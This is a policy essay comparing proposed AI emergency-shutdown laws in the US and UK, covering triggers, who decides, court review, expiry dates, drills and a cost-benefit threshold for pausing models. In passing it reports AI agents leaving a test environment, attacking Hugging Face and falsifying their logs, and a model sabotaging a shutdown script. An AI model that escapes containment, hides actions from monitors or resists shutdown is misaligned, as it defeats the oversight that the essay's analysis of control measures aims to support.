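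The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another House bill, by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, also appeared in the week of OpenAI's disclosure. It was less rushed than the timing suggests, because it grew out of a draft the two had released in June and, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, went through seven weeks of real revision. The bill's main political problem is that it would override state safety laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are more protective, but Broadband Breakfast found no revised bill text by the end of the month.

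In September, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that combined a duty of care for AI firms with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled. The SAFE AI Act, introduced in the Senate in July, instead concerns which models federal agencies may use, according to AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026).

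Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. After safety advocates criticized it, the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

California's proposal is the most recent and the least detailed. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 18 November 2026) presents recommendations from a state agency that consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The state would set baseline safety standards, require companies to have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Legislators would have to pass these measures into law, and Newsom leaves office in January.

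The table compares the three texts that are specific enough to set side by side.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | An incident has occurred: a model sabotages a shutdown, hides something from its monitors, escapes control, or does unintended damage (10 deaths or $100 million) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Review afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Secretary of Commerce | Review afterwards |
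| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A judge in Washington, at the government's request | Showing beforehand |

### The trigger

Under the Kill Switch Act, DHS could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". That may be early enough when the incident is a model hiding something from its monitors, which can happen long before any damage. But when the incident is unintended damage, DHS could not issue an order until ten people had died or $100 million had been lost.

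Under the other two texts, officials could act before anyone is hurt, but they would have to forecast a catastrophe of a particular size from a particular cause. The size thresholds come from California's existing law, whose definition of catastrophic risk ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. Anthropic's list of causes seems shorter than California's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. California's law also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

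None of the three triggers fits the Hugging Face break-in well. The damage was far below $1 billion, and officials would have struggled to show that a catastrophe was imminent. The agents' behaviour matches the Kill Switch Act's idea of lost control, but the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others. OpenAI's critics could dispute the testing exclusion, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably rely on that phrase.

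The revenue test could exclude new models. A company is covered if it earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means the particular model, a model released in July 2026 is outside the law until 2027 at the earliest, because it earned nothing in 2025. If it means all of the company's large models together, there is no gap. DHS could settle the point when it makes its required annual update to these definitions, but it would be easier to fix the wording now.

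Senate language in the Congressional Record offers a better starting point for a pause or shutdown trigger. Its list of harms includes a substantial loss of anyone's ability to contain, disable or terminate an AI. Officials could apply such a trigger without forecasting a death toll, and testers can check it directly by trying to switch the system off.

### How sure officials need to be

A trigger needs to specify how large a harm must be and how probable it must be before officials act. The required probability depends on the consequences of being wrong.

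Let p be the probability that the danger is real. If officials halt a model and the danger turns out to be imaginary, they have wasted C, the cost of a needless halt. If the danger is real, they prevent a loss L, which here means the loss after subtracting the cost of the halt itself. On average a halt prevents pL and wastes (1 − p)C. It is worth ordering when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

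p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the loss prevented is $5 billion. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Action | Cost if needless | Worth ordering if the probability of real danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| One-day pause | $50 million | 1% |
| One-month shutdown | $1 billion | 17% |

Suppose an alarm catches 90% of real events, which happen on one day in 1,000, and also goes off on 1% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days, it will sound on average 0.9 times for a real event and about 10 times falsely. When it sounds, the danger is therefore real about 8% of the time. That is well above the 1% threshold for a pause and well below the 17% threshold for a shutdown, so an official with only the alarm to go on should order a pause.

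Over the 1,000 days, pausing for a day at every alarm would waste about $500 million and prevent $4.5 billion in losses on average. Shutting down for a month at every alarm would prevent the same losses but waste about $10 billion.

The pause also gives officials time to run a second test. If that test is as accurate as the alarm and its errors are independent of the alarm's, a second positive result raises the probability from 8% to 89%, which easily justifies the month's shutdown. Independence is hard to achieve, because a second test that relies on the same logs would repeat the first one's mistakes, and a model that has falsified its logs could fool both.

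The conclusion depends heavily on how often real events happen, which nobody knows. If they happen on one day in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, only 0.9% of alarms are correct, just below the 1% needed, and even a pause isn't worth it. The example also assumes that a one-day pause prevents the whole loss, which is true if the harm would have happened that day or if officials find and fix the problem in time. With an 8% chance of real danger, the pause is still worth it as long as it prevents at least 11% of the $5 billion loss. The example also puts deaths and money on one scale, which many people would reject. Giving deaths more weight raises L and lowers both thresholds.

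Even so, the formula is useful for reading the legal texts. A judge who must find that a catastrophe is more likely than not applies a 50% threshold. That threshold is right under the formula only if a needless halt does as much harm as the catastrophe, which is absurd for a one-day pause. So a law with one standard of proof for every action will be too strict for short pauses or too lax for long shutdowns.

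### Who decides

Both House bills give the decision to a cabinet member. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. All four are political appointees. The consultation requirement guards somewhat against a personal vendetta, though the officials all answer to the same president.

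Whoever decides to pause or shut down a model will depend on evidence from others. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organisation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that these organisations would need a federal licence and could see unredacted records at any time. Anthropic's draft relies on evaluators who need only register with the Commerce Department. Both schemes let developers pay the people who check them. Anthropic's draft forbids making the payment depend on the results, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. A licence that officials can take away gives it a reason to be strict, so the FRONTIER Act has the better design here.

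Both schemes give evaluators 72 hours to tell the government about an imminent risk, but anyone who believes that a model may be about to kill 50 people should report it the same day. In Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours start when the assessment ends, and the assessment may take weeks. Starting them at the first serious suspicion would produce more false alarms, but officials could respond with short pauses, which do little harm.

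### Graded actions

The Kill Switch Act has the fullest list of actions short of a shutdown. In writing its rules, DHS would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model's output, limit its computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model, or move whatever depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. DHS could also require a company to block a particular account, user or pattern of use. Such a block might have been enough in June, if the government could describe the requests that got around Fable 5's safeguards.

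The bill's graded list of measures is meant for a "credible risk" of an incident, when small measures are most useful, but DHS could issue an emergency order only after an incident had occurred. A company would therefore be equipped to act early, but DHS could not order it to do so. Letting DHS order the least disruptive measures on a credible risk, while keeping shutdowns for actual incidents, would fix this and would match the arithmetic above.

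California's report recommends the earliest intervention, a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. Officials could use this power before any single model had caused harm. They would have to decide how much automation is too much, and the companies would hold almost all the evidence.

An order also has to cost less to obey than to ignore. If a shutdown cost a company $1 billion a month, or about $33 million a day, a company that cared only about money might defy the order and pay the Kill Switch Act's largest fine of $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's fine is lower, at $10 million a day per violation, but wilful violation would also be a crime, and executives could face prison.

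### Court review, before or after

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a judge in Washington before it could halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this may make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two models without going to a judge first, which supports that reading. Anthropic has an obvious interest here, as the company facing such restrictions, though it describes the bill as policy it has advocated since June.

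Going to court first can be quick. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary without hearing the other side, and an Australian court ruled on the Wakeley stabbing video within a week of the regulator's order. But the need for proof slows a case down. In the first days of an incident, the government may believe that the chance of disaster is 8%, and a judge would probably refuse to find that risk "imminent".

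Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before any court review. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. Once the order is issued, the developer can demand a quick administrative hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington.

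Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued the order to reconsider it, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington. Appeals courts normally work from a written record and don't hear witnesses, which isn't ideal for a dispute about an AI model's recent behavior.

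Court review after the fact suits short measures that do little harm, because a mistaken pause would end before a court could prevent it. In a shutdown lasting months, the government has time to gather evidence and should have to present it to a judge. A law could let officials act alone for a few days and require a court's approval after that. None of the three texts does this, though the FRONTIER Act comes closest.

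### The expiry date

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk passes. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for its orders, so a company would have to persuade the Secretary or a court to end one. A Secretary who fears being blamed for a second incident would have little reason to agree.

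The American market halts end after 15 minutes whatever has happened to prices, and that is mostly harmless. But a dangerous model is still dangerous after a 45-day pause if nobody has fixed it. So a pause's expiry date works as a deadline for a new decision, and the conditions for resuming matter at least as much as the date. In July, for example, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after an outage, and the agents rebuilt their message board because whatever had led them to build it was still there.

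Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them (UK Parliament, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Under the amendment, data centres would need monitoring and safeguards in place before they could resume operations after an incident, according to TechRound.

### Drills

The British proposal is also the clearest on practice. Operators would have to take part in emergency exercises and have systems capable of carrying out a shutdown order. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down, and DHS would have to verify by audit or inspection that a company had carried out an order. But the bill doesn't require anyone to test that ability beforehand, so the first test could come during an emergency.

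American exchanges discovered a mismatch in their reopening plans while preparing for a test of trading halts. In March 2020, CME still had to stop futures trading by hand because it did not receive the halt signal. AI companies have a similar weak point, because many sell their models through several cloud providers as well as directly. An order to the developer to pause a model has to reach all of these providers, and a drill would measure how long that takes.

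A drill should also include the customers, because testing whether a developer can cut off access doesn't test whether a hospital's staff can work for a day without the model.

The Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing, so if a model sabotaged a shutdown during a company's drill, DHS could not treat the result as a covered incident or issue an order because of it, even though it would be a clear warning before any harm occurred. There is a reason for the exclusion, since a company that could lose its product over a bad test result might stop testing. Requiring companies to report such results and repeat the drill until the model passes would preserve most of the incentive to test and still inform officials in time.

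### What companies have promised to do themselves

AI companies made contingency rules for their own models before governments did. These "if-then commitments" pair a dangerous capability with a response. For example, if tests show that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the company will add specified safeguards or withhold the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

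The commitments have had some effect on safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter set of protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. A trigger ought to work this way, prompting a graded response even under uncertainty. The promise to stop has held up less well. Anthropic's 2023 policy said the company would not train a more capable model without adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026, as Time reported. A company can rewrite its own rule when following it becomes burdensome, even though the rule was meant to apply in exactly that situation.

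Anthropic then paused anyway. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

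By the definitions used for regulators, this is closer to an ad hoc measure than a contingency rule, because no published trigger prompted it. The release pause ends when the filters are good enough, but the company decides when that is. The effect on the field may be slight. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, since other developers carry on. That estimate doesn't include the benefit to Anthropic of securing its own systems in those six weeks, which was the stated purpose.

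The threshold formula helps explain why companies pause less than the public might want. Suppose a company would bear only $500 million of the $5 billion loss, through lawsuits and lost business, but the whole $50 million cost of a one-day pause. Pausing would then be worth it for the company only if the alarm had more than a 9% chance of being right. The alarm in the example is right 8% of the time, so the company would ignore it, while a regulator who counted everybody's losses would act. This could explain OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its hacking test continue after a monitoring alert, although staff may have misjudged the alert.

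Still, a company can move faster than any regulator. An internal rule that stopped a test whenever an agent reached the internet without permission would have ended OpenAI's test in May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. No regulator could have ordered that stop, because nobody outside the company knew what had happened. A law could require companies to write such automatic stops and have an independent evaluator check that they work. California's "verified" containment protocols could include them.

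### Where markets and takedowns are a poor guide

Trading in a share effectively stops once the exchanges and their clearing houses stop, but an AI model is a file that anyone with a copy can run. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes weights for download may fall outside it, and could not shut down the copies anyway. Drawing on experience with intimate images and the Christchurch video, sites that host models could store the hash of a dangerous one and block exact copies. However, people routinely compress and retrain open models, which changes the file, and private downloads would remain. The decision to stop an open-weight model therefore has to come before publication. The FRONTIER Act could allow this because its orders cover development and internal use as well as deployment. Such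 orders would also matter for a model whose weights somebody was trying to steal, though not for long after the theft.

Halting a model also takes away something people use to work, whereas a trading halt leaves them holding their shares. Italian programmers got around the loss of ChatGPT in 2023 within days, but companies have since built models into services that can't wait that long. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Kill Switch Act raises this worry about continuity. The bill tells DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. That standard doesn't mention the harm the order itself does to patients or to a power grid. It should, since that harm is a large part of C.

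Switching to a backup model may not remove the danger. An earlier version may have the same weakness, and customers who change suppliers overnight may get a model with worse safeguards. Unlike a market-wide trading halt, which stops everyone at once and so gives no trader an advantage, an order against one developer sends its customers to competitors. The developer then has a strong reason to fight the order, and its competitors have a reason to ask for one.

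Britain's proposal to shut down data centres could disrupt other services, because a data centre may also run payroll systems and hospital records. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, but switching off a large data centre could itself threaten essential services. It also would not stop a model running abroad. Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, and ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports the criticism that Britain also has to reduce its reliance on foreign technology.

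The last difference is that an AI model may react to being halted. Traders try to get ahead of a trading halt, but the shares themselves do nothing. Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems at the time and may only have been trying to finish them. It is an old model by now, and the experiment was artificial. But sabotage for that reason would still be enough to make a shutdown fail. The Kill Switch Act lists sabotage of a shutdown first among its covered incidents, which suggests that its drafters take the possibility seriously.

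DHS could check compliance using a company's own telemetry, the data its systems send back about what they are doing. But if agents have already falsified their records, as OpenAI's did, telemetry might show an idle model while copies keep running. Inspectors would need measurements that the model cannot tamper with, such as the electricity a building draws or the traffic on its network cables. For the same reason, the crude British option of cutting the power to a building may belong at the very end of the list. It takes down everything else inside the building, but it works whether or not the model complies.
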